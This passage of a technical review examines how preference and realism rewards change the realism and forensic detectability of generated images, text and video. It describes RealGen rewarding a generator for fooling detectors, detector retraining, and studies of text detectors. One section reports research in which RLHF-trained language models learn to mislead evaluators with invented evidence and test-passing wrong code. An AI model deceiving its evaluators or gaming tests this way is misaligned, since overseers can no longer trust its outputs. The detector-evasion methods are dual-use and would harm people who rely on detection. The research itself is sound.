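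### Reward models and real photographs

A realism reward should give real photographs high scores. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, does so for photographs that break the usual rules of beauty. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. They captioned each one without mentioning the effect, used another generator to make a clean image from the caption, and scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the effect.

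The photograph matched this prompt better by design, but HPSv3 scored the clean generated image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13 for effects that imitate degraded film, even though HPSv3's training data included real photographs as examples of the highest quality. The team chose unusual photographs, so the result doesn't show that HPSv3 scores generated images above ordinary good photographs. But blur, grain and bad exposure are also common in pictures people take in a hurry, and a generator trained on HPSv3's scores would learn to avoid them.

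Preference-tuned generators have trouble producing effects such as blur, poor lighting or clashing colours, even on request. Guo and colleagues gave ten generators 300 prompts that asked for such effects. One of the generators was FLUX.1-dev, trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and a score for matching the prompt. In about 64% of cases, it showed the requested effects no better than when it was given the ordinary version of the prompt. It also had trouble with unhappy faces. On an automatic measure of whether a face shows the requested emotion, DanceGRPO training raised its score for happiness from 0.50 to 0.61 but cut its score for anger from 0.51 to 0.27.

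This is the overshoot that theory predicts. Each image may have fewer defects than a typical photograph, but the set as a whole looks suspiciously perfect.

### Where training does improve realism

Hong and colleagues found an apparent exception when they tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a small and comparatively weak generator, on HPS. Its realism score on an automated benchmark rose from 0.355 to 0.452. Rewards for drawing the right objects also raised the score, to between 0.41 and 0.48, although they don't measure beauty or realism. A weak generator makes so many gross errors that almost any sensible training may remove some of them. But when the researchers inspected the images, they still found over-saturated colours after HPS training, and duplicated limbs and warped objects after every kind of training they tried.

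Adding a reward that penalised artefacts raised the realism score further, from 0.452 to 0.576, but lowered the aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55. At least on this benchmark, some of the aesthetic gain from HPS training had limited realism.

Human judgements can work well as a reward when raters answer a narrow question. *We Still See Broken Limbs* (Käs, Schönherr and Leibe, 2026) introduced BACON, a dataset of 10,002 comparisons between generated pictures of people. Ten annotators judged which body was more anatomically correct, considering features such as the number of limbs, proportions and joints, and ignoring beauty and the match to the prompt. They chose neither image in 33% of cases.

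The team used these judgements in three ways to improve SDXL, a generator from 2023. They trained a scoring network on the judgements and used it as a reward. They also applied DPO directly to the pairs. For the third method, they generated ten images for each prompt and kept the one the network scored highest. Combining this selection with preference training cut the rate of severe anatomical errors to 4.1%. FLUX.1-dev, which has more than four times as many parameters, had a higher rate.

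Some of that improvement comes from discarding nine out of ten images, which takes extra computation every time someone uses the generator. Käs and colleagues also show that errors remained frequent in difficult poses, such as a high jumper in mid-air. Even a body with the right number of limbs can have waxy skin. BACON shows that human choices can remove a visible flaw, provided people are asked to look for it.

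A reward model can also learn realism from photographs, without people choosing between images. For each of about 10,000 real portraits, Li and colleagues generated three imitations from its caption and trained a reward model to pick the artificial-looking picture from each pair. It was right about 96% of the time on new pairs, while the vision-language model they started from was close to chance. They then used GRPO to tune FLUX.1-dev on this reward combined with another for general quality.

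GRPO normally compares fakes only with one another, but the team also put a real photograph into each group. The training could then reward the denoising path that leads to the photograph. Both the new rewards and the photographs seemed to be necessary. On the team's own measure of content quality, which covers artefacts, the new rewards alone lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.51, but adding the photographs raised it to 0.97.

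Across 100 pairs, five undergraduates then compared the results with images from FLUX.1-dev and from a version tuned with DanceGRPO, and favoured the new method on realism. The study is small, but its result is consistent with Tencent's. In both, the same base model looked more real after training on a reward aimed at realism, and people rated it above the version with ordinary preference training.

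### How Krea trains its generators

Krea has tried to build generators without the AI look, and it released its first open one, FLUX.1 Krea, in 2025. It started with a raw version of FLUX.1-dev, before the usual tuning, and tuned it to its own team's taste instead of an average of many people's. In a release statement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company that makes FLUX says the model overcomes the over-saturated look and matches FLUX1.1 [pro], one of its closed models, in human preference tests. If so, people can like a picture without the AI look. Shen and colleagues report that FLUX.1-dev did better still in their own human evaluation after about ten minutes of SRPO training on 32 processors.

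In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues write that Krea removed AI-generated images from the initial training data for its next generator because even a small proportion biased the output. In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2* (2026), Krea's Sangwu Lee called the look of synthetic images unusually "sticky". A generator can thus inherit the AI look from another generator's pictures. After the initial training, Krea used a small, hand-picked set of attractive images, partly to correct excessive saturation and texture problems.

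Preference training came next, in two rounds. The first used many automatically produced pairs. The second used only human choices, which Krea collected from people in the company who knew the generator's weaknesses. These raters may notice artificial textures that the public would miss, but they also make the model reflect the taste of a small group.

The last stage was a form of GRPO with separate rewards for aesthetics, following the prompt, legible text and freedom from artefacts. Krea found that with only the aesthetics and prompt rewards, the generator could learn to make images that seemed plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose vision-language models often missed these errors, so the company trained a separate reward model to detect them. The report does not measure how much this improved realism.

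Krea also found that preference training can add artefacts. DPO's loss depends only on how much the preferred image's probability changes relative to the rejected image's. A generator that halves the preferred image's probability and cuts the rejected image's to a tenth therefore gets the same loss as one that makes the preferred image five times as likely and leaves the rejected image's probability unchanged. Krea's generator made both images less likely, at different rates. Its output drifted away from what it had learned in its initial training, and high-frequency artefacts appeared late in the process. Krea changed the loss to reduce the drift.

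These experiments relied on human grades and automatic quality scores. None tested the tuned images with independent forensic detectors, so they did not measure whether such artefacts make an image easier to detect. The annotators who gave SRPO's pictures top grades for realism judged only what they could see, and the pictures may still have carried invisible traces from the decoder.

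## Training on realism or on a detector's verdict: effects on forensic detection

Training a generator for realism makes its images harder for existing detectors to recognise, even when no detector is used in the training. Training it directly against detectors has a larger effect. General preference training doesn't seem to help images escape detection, and in the most direct comparison it made them slightly easier to detect. The main experiments used existing detectors without retraining them. Retraining a detector on evasive images can make it more accurate, but nobody seems to have tried this with images from the most realistic tuned generators.

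### A reward for fooling detectors

The main evidence comes from *RealGen*, in which researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and several universities tried to generate images that people can't tell from photographs. They reasoned that a more realistic image has fewer artefacts and so should be harder for a detector to classify as fake. They therefore rewarded FLUX.1-dev for fooling detectors.

The reward has three parts. The first comes from Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model that judges whether an image is real and explains its answer. It checks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur, and this part of the reward is the probability it assigns to "real". The second part comes from OmniAID and covers statistical traces such as frequency patterns and abnormal noise. The third measures how well the image matches the prompt, so that the generator can't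 gain realism by ignoring the prompt.

The team's comparison of rewards uses both detectors together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The team also used the detectors to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts. It learned to add scenic detail and natural imperfections. RealGen can run without this rewriter, and the results below are from runs without it unless otherwise noted.

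### Four versions of one generator

To measure realism, the team built RealBench, a set of 1,000 captioned photographs in seven categories, with extra weight on portraits. A generator makes images from the captions, and several detectors estimate the probability that each image is real. The detector scores below are averages of these probabilities, scaled from 0 to 100, so a higher score means the detectors rated the images as more likely to be real.

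Two of the evaluators, Effort and GPT-5, had no role in the reward. Effort is a detector built on a large pretrained vision model. GPT-5 is a general-purpose OpenAI model, which the team prompted to check the places where artefacts are common. In a separate test, GPT-5 saw two similar images for the same caption, such as a generated image and a photograph, and chose the more realistic one.

The most useful comparison keeps the base model the same and changes the reward:

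| Reward used to tune FLUX.1-dev | Effort score | GPT-5 score | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.6% |
| PickScore (general preference) | 12.75 | 45.15 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 (general preference) | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.4% |

The detector reward more than doubled Effort's score, while both preference rewards lowered it.

The two drops are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. If each average covers 1,000 independent images, the drop is at least 1.4 standard errors after PickScore training and at least 2.2 after HPSv2.1 training. The gain from the detector reward is at least 9 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be sampling noise, but the drops might be. It is safer to conclude that preference training didn't help the images evade Effort than that it made them easier to catch. The comparison also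 uses only one tuned generator per reward, and a second training run could give somewhat different scores.

The detector reward may account for less of the gap in scores than the table suggests. Its scores are identical to those of the finished RealGen model, which the team had first fine-tuned on photographs. The description of the comparison doesn't specify whether the two preference-trained versions also started from that fine-tuned model. If they didn't, some of the gap comes from the fine-tuning on photographs.

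The generator probably learned more than the quirks of the two detectors in its reward. Its score rose by 29.7 points on Forensic-Chat and 16.5 on OmniAID, and by 16.9 on Effort, which it never trained against. If it had learned only those quirks, its gain on Effort would have been much smaller. But the three detectors come from overlapping groups of researchers. Zhiyuan Yan, for example, is the first author of Effort and a co-author of both Forensic-Chat and RealGen. The detectors may therefore share methods or training data, and a detector from an unrelated group would be a harder test.

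The last column seems to show that preference training made images look more real even as Effort rated them more likely to be fake. That is possible, but the judge of realism was GPT-5, and other evidence points the other way. Human annotators in the Tencent experiment saw no gain in realism when the same base model was trained on HPSv2.1. RealGen itself reports that both preference rewards pushed images towards cartoonish or artistic styles and left portraits with oily skin. GPT-5 also rated the HPSv2.1 images as less likely to be real when it saw them one at a time. In the contests, it may have chosen images partly for their appeal rather than their realism.

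*RealGen*'s main results rely on GPT-5 as the judge. The paper refers to a supplement for its human evaluation data, and its project page gives no human ratings. The claim that detector training improves perceived realism therefore rests mostly on an AI's judgments.

### Realism training without a detector

SRPO, Tencent's method for deriving a realism reward from a preference model, provides a cleaner test because its training used no forensic detector. Every detector in RealBench is therefore held out.

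| Generator | Forensic-Chat | OmniAID | Effort | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 40.9 | 21.3 | 14.9 | 12.6% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 57.1 | 32.4 | 18.4 | 37.6% |
| SRPO | 64.1 | 40.1 | 24.7 | 40.7% |
| RealGen | 70.6 | 37.9 | 31.7 | 43.4% |
| RealGen with prompt rewriting | 80.8 | 47.2 | 38.4 | 50.2% |

SRPO scored well above its base model on all three detectors. On OmniAID, it also scored slightly higher than RealGen, which was trained against that detector. But in a second test, on photographic prompts from another dataset, RealGen scored 56.9 on OmniAID and SRPO scored 48.2.

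SRPO and one of the preference-trained versions in the earlier table started from the same base model and used the same reward model, HPSv2.1. Training on the plain HPSv2.1 score lowered Effort's score from 14.9 to 11.5, while SRPO, which contrasts two wordings of the prompt, raised it from 14.9 to 24.7. The two also used different training algorithms, so the change in the reward may not explain the whole gap. But this suggests that a preference model can make a generator's images easier or harder to detect, depending on how developers use it.

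FLUX.1 Krea falls between FLUX.1-dev and SRPO on every detector. Krea started from a rawer version of FLUX.1-dev than the one in the table, so comparing the two isn't a true before-and-after test. *SSAFE* (2026), a study of detectors that use large pretrained vision models, also reports results for FLUX.1-dev and Krea. A detector trained on images from only two generation methods caught 56.4% of FLUX.1-dev's images and 46.3% of Krea's. Three detectors trained on eight or more methods caught about 99% of FLUX.1-dev's images and between 91.6% and 95.8% of Krea's.

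An older generator shows a similar effect. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Realistic Vision, a popular version that its developer fine-tuned on high-quality images to make it more photorealistic, using the same prompts, random seeds and settings for both. Most detectors did well on the original and much worse on Realistic Vision. Many of them were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of 1.5, so part of the drop may have occurred because they were specialised for images like the original's.

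A reward based on appearance reduces invisible traces only indirectly, but a generator can also look less suspicious to a forensic detector just by making different pictures. RealGen's prompt rewriter changes the request but not the generator or its decoder, yet Effort's score rose from 31.7 to 38.4. Either Effort responds partly to visible content and style, or the traces it detects are weaker in some kinds of picture. Some of SRPO's gain could also come from a change in its pictures, since it makes fewer of the smooth, glossy images typical of FLUX.1-dev.

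### Do the most realistic generators escape detection?

RealBench also covers 13 generators other than RealGen, including SRPO and Krea. If looking real and escaping detection went together, the generators with the most wins against photographs would also have the highest detector scores. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders match, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if they are reversed. *RealGen* doesn't report these correlations, so the figures here are new calculations from its published scores.

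| Compared with wins against photographs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat score | 0.73 |
| OmniAID score | 0.70 |
| Effort score | 0.23 |
| HPSv2.1 preference score | −0.02 |

With 13 independent generators, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for Forensic-Chat and OmniAID do, but the one for Effort doesn't. Several of the generators descend from FLUX, so they aren't fully independent, and even the two higher correlations warrant some caution.

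Effort's low correlation comes mostly from a few closed commercial models. GPT-Image-1 won 33.7% of its comparisons with photographs but had the lowest Effort score, 5.7. Google's Nano-Banana won 42.2%, the most of the 13 generators, and scored 11.7. SeedDream 3.0 won 36.4% and scored 8.9. GPT-5 rated these generators as fairly realistic, while Effort rated their images more likely to be fake than those from the much less convincing FLUX.1-dev.

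Among the nine open generators, the correlation between Effort's score and wins is 0.87. This split was chosen after the fact and nine generators are few, so the result can't establish that open and closed generators differ. One explanation is that Effort detects something in the closed models' images that the open models' images lack. For instance, GPT-Image-1's images have a yellow-green cast that the RealGen team noticed by eye.

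The preference score is unrelated to realism in this comparison, and its correlation with Effort's score is −0.30. This correlation is too weak to show that preferred generators are easier to detect, but it does not suggest that they are harder to detect. *REALIS* (2026), a detection benchmark, likewise finds that preference-based quality is not a direct proxy for how hard images are to detect.

The contest and GPT-5's detector score should not count as separate confirmations, because GPT-5 produced both and their rankings of the 13 generators have a correlation of 0.92.

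### What an average score leaves out

RealBench's detector scores are average probabilities, not error rates. RealGen's average on Effort is 31.7. If every image scored 31.7, a detector with its threshold at 50 would catch them all. If 63% of the images scored 50 and the rest scored 0, it could miss 63%. The average for FLUX.1-dev, RealGen's base model, is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 0% to 30%. RealGen therefore probably gets more images past Effort than FLUX.1-dev does, but the published averages don't show how many.

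The main results also lack detector scores for RealBench's real photographs. Without them, nobody can calculate an AUC or choose a sensible threshold. If Effort gives photographs an average of 95, a lower threshold would probably catch most of RealGen's images with few false alarms. If photographs average 40, Effort was already a poor detector, and fooling it means less. The second possibility is plausible, because a released version of Effort had a balanced accuracy of only 68.6% when Cao and colleagues tested it on images from FLUX. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on fakes and on real images, so guessing gives 50%. RealGen may have used a different version of Effort.

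Recalibration can sometimes undo a shift in a detector's scores without retraining. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a detector's output with a single number, fitted by default on 100 images from the test set. This adjustment could recover part of the loss if RealGen's images still score lower than most photographs, but it couldn't help where the scores of fakes and photographs overlap.

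### Retraining the detector

Forensic companies can collect images from a new generator and train on them, so RealBench's results with fixed detectors understate what detection could achieve. Nobody seems to have published a replication of RealGen that first trains a detector on its images. The nearest experiment is by Cao and colleagues, who trained a generator to fool a detector in order to build a better detector.

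The researchers started with a standard image classifier trained to detect images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tuned that generator to produce images that the classifier would label as real, with a penalty for straying too far from the images it would otherwise have made. They then trained the classifier on these evasive images, labelled as fakes, together with ordinary fakes and photographs.

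Across seven benchmarks, the detector's balanced accuracy rose from 63.5% to 78.1%. These benchmarks contain images from many other generators, so what the detector learned generalized beyond the one evasive model. Repeating the cycle twice, each time tuning the generator against the improved detector, raised accuracy to 79.4% and then 80.1%.

Part of the gain could have come simply from more training data, so the team also ran comparisons on five of the benchmarks:

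| Extra training images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5% |
| Images with adversarial changes to the pixels | 70.6% |
| Images with adversarial changes during generation | 70.2% |
| Images from the generator tuned to fool the detector | 76.0% |

A generator that evades one detector can therefore supply useful training data for the next detector. The retrained detector also remained accurate on Realistic Vision, the photorealistic model on which most other detectors failed.

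The experiment also suggests that detectors share many weaknesses, which may explain why RealGen's evasion carried over to Effort. When the team tuned generators against three different detectors, the resulting images largely overlapped in a map of one detector's internal features. Training on images from all three added only 0.7 points of accuracy over training on images from one. But the map covers only one detector's features, and the images could differ in ways those features don't capture.

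The evasive images also overlapped on the map with images from FLUX, Midjourney and DALL·E 3, and had similar noise patterns. This suggests that the generator fooled the detector partly by losing the familiar traces of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping traces that other generators share. Such an image can evade the detector without being statistically close to a photograph. Evasion also does not guarantee a good picture. When the team removed the penalty for straying, the evasive images' average HPSv3 preference score fell from 4.37 to 0.01.

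These results don't show whether the generator or the detector would come out ahead after more rounds. The team reports each retrained detector's accuracy on the benchmarks, but not how many of the newly tuned generator's images it catches. Small gains in later rounds could mean that the generator had stopped finding new ways to evade detection, or that training on its new images did little to improve detection of images from other generators.

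Images from newer generators are also harder to detect. In a second version of the experiment, with a stronger detector that began at 87.4%, average accuracy rose to 93.9%. On images from FLUX, the model family that RealGen and SRPO are based on, the same detector improved from 49.3% to only 66.8%. It had never trained on FLUX images, evasive or otherwise, so a detector trained on them might do much better.

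### Rewards that learn from reference images

Some developers train their own reward model to distinguish the generator's images from a set of reference images, instead of using a ready-made detector. The result depends heavily on the references. In theory, if they are real photographs and the reward model distinguishes perfectly, this training would remove both visible flaws and invisible traces.

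*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Adv-GRPO and applies it to Stable Diffusion 3. One version starts with a preference model such as PickScore as the reward model. When the generator's images score higher on average than the reference images, the team treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains the reward model to rate the references higher again. Another version uses a general vision model with a small added classifier, which scores the whole image and random patches of it.

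The team generated its reference images with Qwen-Image, an open image model, instead of using photographs. Even if Adv-GRPO worked perfectly, it would make images that resemble Qwen-Image's output. In RealBench, Qwen-Image won 18.3% of its contests against photographs and scored 17.1 on Effort, so a perfect imitation of it would still be fairly easy to recognise. Qwen-Image references are a good choice for improving a weaker generator's general quality. People preferred the tuned images to the base model's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, but that is little evidence about realism.

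Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, do use real photographs. In the first stage of their method, RealAlign, the generator learns to make photographs more probable relative to its own images. In the second, an older generator redraws the most eye-catching parts of a photograph, which usually makes them worse. The team then uses DPO to train the generator to favour the original over the altered copy. With only 512 pairs, this performed comparably to ordinary preference training on several automatic measures.

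The labels in these pairs record where each image came from, so raters don't have to see the difference. Training could therefore affect invisible traces as well as visible flaws. But the decoders of the two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, do not change, so decoder traces would probably survive. The photographs are also unrepresentative, because they are professional work and the team kept those with above-average colourfulness. A generator that imitated them perfectly would still lack the dull, badly lit pictures common on people's phones.

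Neither project set out to measure forensic detection. Mao and colleagues assess their images with preference scores, checks on prompts and lettering, similarity to the references and human ratings. The supplement to the conference version of *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2026) adds examples and details of the human evaluation, but no detection test. Chen and colleagues' main results are preference and realism scores. Running a few public detectors on the tuned images would take little extra work and show whether learning from photographs reduces forensic traces more than learning from another generator's output.

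In *UniGenDet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question by training a generator and a detector together, starting with BAGEL, a model that can both create and interpret images. After the detector had learned to recognise fakes, they gave the generator noisy versions of real photographs and trained its internal features to match those the detector extracted from the clean originals. This training did not directly reward the generator for fooling the detector.

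The paper describes this as making images more robust against forensic analysis, but its experiments don't test that. The detector was right about 98% of the time on standard benchmarks, which consist of other generators' images. For the tuned generator, the team measured the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the features a vision network extracts from generated and real images. The distance fell from 22.9 to 17.5, so the generated images became closer to real ones in that network's features, but a forensic detector may rely on quite different features.

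## Comparable experiments in text, speech and video

Training language models to give answers that people like seems to make their writing easier to recognise as generated. The evidence is more direct than for images because many developers release both a base model and the finished assistant, so researchers can give both the same task and run detectors on the results. However, the two models differ by all of post-training, which includes imitating example answers and safety training as well as training on preferences.

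Text also has no pixels or decoder. A reader sees every word, so most traces are visible in principle, but few readers count how often a phrase or sentence pattern comes up.

### The same openings, continued by base and tuned models

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) took the openings of 500 human-written texts, 100 each of essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. They had the openings continued by eight pairs of base and tuned models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human-written continuation and filtered out garbled text from the base models.

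They first compared the continuations with a very large collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. The table shows the share of words that fall in a run of at least ten words that also appears in that collection.

| Type of text | Human | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short stories | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 19% | 8% | 5% |
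| College essays | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 55% | 25% | 12% |

The human figures are inflated because the collection includes some of the human texts' sources. The comparison between base and tuned models is more informative, and the tuned models overlap less with the collection than the base models do in all five types of text.

The team then ran seven detectors. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9% respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag tuned text more often, and it had a higher false positive rate on human writing.

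Pangram and GPTZero, the two most accurate detectors in the study, also showed the largest gaps between their detection rates for tuned text and base-model text. This is partly because the accuracy ranking measures how well each detector separates tuned text from human text. A high-ranking detector must catch most tuned text, so it has more room for a gap. But a detector could rank highly and also catch base-model text, and these two missed more than 90% of it.

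Base models got the human opening as a document to continue, while tuned models got an instruction to write about the topic and begin with the same words. When the team gave three pairs of base and tuned models the same raw text, the tuned models' detection rate was still higher, by 51 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B. The prompt format therefore explains only part of the gap.

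The tuned text was also better by ordinary standards. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it to base-model text for fluency in 94% of comparisons and for relevance in 97%, with ties counted as half.

Anand and colleagues can't say which part of post-training causes the effect, so preference training may contribute a lot or a little. Finding out would require starting from one base model and varying each part separately.

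### Is base-model text really harder to detect?

A detector that has seen base-model text can recognise it well. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, introduce DivEye, a detector that measures how predictable a text is from one word to the next. A small language model, usually GPT-2, estimates the probability of each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The word's surprisal is

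$$S(x_t) = -\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a surprisal of about 10. DivEye reduces a text's surprisals to nine numbers that describe their average, their spread and how abruptly they rise and fall. When the researchers compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, the human essays tended to have a higher average surprisal and more variation.

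They also tested eight versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. They trained one detector on human text and text from all eight versions, then tested it on new text from each version. It was least accurate on the base model, at 97.33%, and had perfect accuracy on the versions trained with DPO and those trained to reason at length before answering.

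The difference is in the same direction as in the larger study, but it is so small that it could easily be chance. An accuracy of 97.33% would correspond to four mistakes in 150 texts.

The high accuracy on the base model matters more, because it suggests that base-model text isn't especially close to human writing. Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than one in ten base-model texts, but a detector trained on such text made very few mistakes. The two studies used different texts and mostly different models, so this is not a controlled comparison. The commercial detectors may have missed base-model text because they were trained to recognise text from finished assistants, which produce most of the generated text their customers meet.

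Post-training makes text much easier to catch with detectors tuned to the style of AI assistants, but it could have a far smaller effect on how well the best possible detector performs.

### Why tuning might make writing more regular

Both teams propose that post-training narrows the range of a model's writing. Basani and Chen suggest it reduces the natural variation in surprisal, which makes the text easier to tell from a person's. Anand and colleagues suggest the narrowing occurs because people select polished, structured and helpful answers for the training data.

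The formula for perfect tuning shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model has ten equally likely ways to begin an answer, and the raters' favourite scores one point higher than the rest. With $\beta=0.5$, tuning raises the favourite's share from 10% to 45%. A detector can't tell who wrote a text from one such opening, but a long answer contains many similar choices, and the detector can add up the evidence from them. A rater who compares two answers at a time has little chance to notice that thousands of other answers begin the same way.

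A narrower range of writing is also consistent with the smaller overlap with older text, if the phrasings that tuned models favour were uncommon in human writing before 2023. But neither team isolated this cause. The OLMo test measured the detector's accuracy, not how much the writing narrowed at each stage.

How detectable a generator's output is after training depends on what the training rewards. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, showed that developers can also tune language models to evade detectors.

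### Natural writing that detectors still flag

A language model can become easier to detect even as its writing becomes more natural. In *PolyAlign*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to make small language models answer as people would in a given situation, such as a casual chat or a factual search. They grouped human answers by language, type of exchange and length, and measured the usual range of linguistic features in each group.

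One of their methods, Bucket-SFT, fine-tunes a model on human answers and gives every group equal weight. Another, HDPO, adds a term to DPO that favours answers within the human range. The table gives the English results. Four people rated each answer's naturalness from 1 to 5. The detection rates are averages over four models.

| Training | Naturalness | Flagged by Binoculars | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by RADAR |
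|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 49% | 30% | 99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers | 4.50 | 35% | 16% | 91% |
| DPO | 3.10 | 55% | 32% | 97% |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.75 | 36% | 14% | 92% |
| HDPO | 4.85 | 46% | 24% | 96% |

HDPO received the highest rating for naturalness, but detectors flagged its answers more often than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and detector. In Chinese, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT gave the same result for all four models, but RADAR gave the opposite one. Teja and colleagues conclude that low detectability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for natural writing.

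Plain DPO got the lowest rating for naturalness, even though the team built preference pairs with a human answer as the winner and a model's answer as the loser, which should push a model towards human writing. This may be the problem that Krea had with images, where DPO made winners as well as losers less likely.

The detectors are a weak point of this comparison. RADAR flagged about nine in ten English answers regardless of the training method, so it is little help in comparing them. Also, the naturalness rating actually measured overall response quality, and nobody asked the raters to tell the answers from human ones.

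### Errors that evaluators miss

Training on approval can also hide mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

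In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators of the question-answering task had three minutes for each output. The ten students who checked programs had ten minutes and could run the code. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

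| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging whether outputs were correct. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they had not become careless.

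Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the team rewarded correctness itself, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

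Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these numbers and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original numbers therefore show what can happen when a reward is badly flawed, but they are a poor guide to how often normal training teaches models to mislead.

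Even if the figures held up, they would not measure forensic detection, because the evaluators were judging whether a model's answer was correct, not whether a model had written it. A reader can believe an invented statistic in a text that Pangram immediately flags as AI-written. The closest parallel in images is a picture with perfect hands but impossible shadows, made by a generator whose raters looked only at the hands.

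### Real footage as the winner

Preference training can make movement in generated video look better to viewers, but that doesn't show how it affects forensic detection. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with CogVideoX-5B, an open video generator that often produces people who move unnaturally. They note that several attempts at the same scene can all have badly tangled limbs, which leaves raters without a good one to choose.

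They solved this by using real footage as the winner. They collected videos of everyday actions such as eating, walking and playing sports, and captioned each with the help of a vision-language model. The generator made three clips from each caption, and these clips served as the losers. The team then trained the generator with a version of DPO, without a reward model.

Viewers ranked the results against those of four alternatives, and the team converted the rankings into scores:

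| Training | Overall quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (CogVideoX-5B) | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| LiFT (learned reward) | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| VideoAlign (learned reward) | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 |

The paper calls these scores win rates, but shares of head-to-head wins would average 50, and the five scores for overall quality average 65, so the scores are safest to read as a ranking. RealDPO came first on both measures. The two methods with learned rewards had mixed results, much like general preference training in images.

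The viewers did not try to tell the clips from real footage, and the study's five criteria did not include forensic detection. As with RealAlign's photographs, the generator could in principle learn from the real footage to avoid some traces that viewers can't see. Traces left by the decoder would remain, because Cheng and colleagues compare real and generated clips in compressed form.

Under the same theory, tuning a synthetic voice on listeners' ratings of naturalness should remove flaws that people hear, such as flat intonation. Many speech generators also have a decoder, and its inaudible traces should largely survive if tuning leaves the decoder unchanged. Testing this would require running audio deepfake detectors on speech from the same generator before and after tuning.

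### Does the pattern match the one in images?

General approval training does not appear to help output escape detection in either text or images, but training against detectors does. Approval training seems to affect detection much more in text, where post-training raised Pangram's detection rate by 89 percentage points. In the image experiment with FLUX.1-dev, the two preference rewards changed the held-out detector's results only slightly. But the text comparison covers all of post-training, while the image comparison changed only the reward.

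The likely mechanisms also differ. An image generator can win raters' approval and still leave traces in the pixels that they can't see, whereas a language model's text may be detectable because of the style that raters prefer. The video results fit the pattern for human viewers, since a reward aimed at realism worked better than general ones, but the experiments didn't test forensic detection.

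## Studies of whether people can tell

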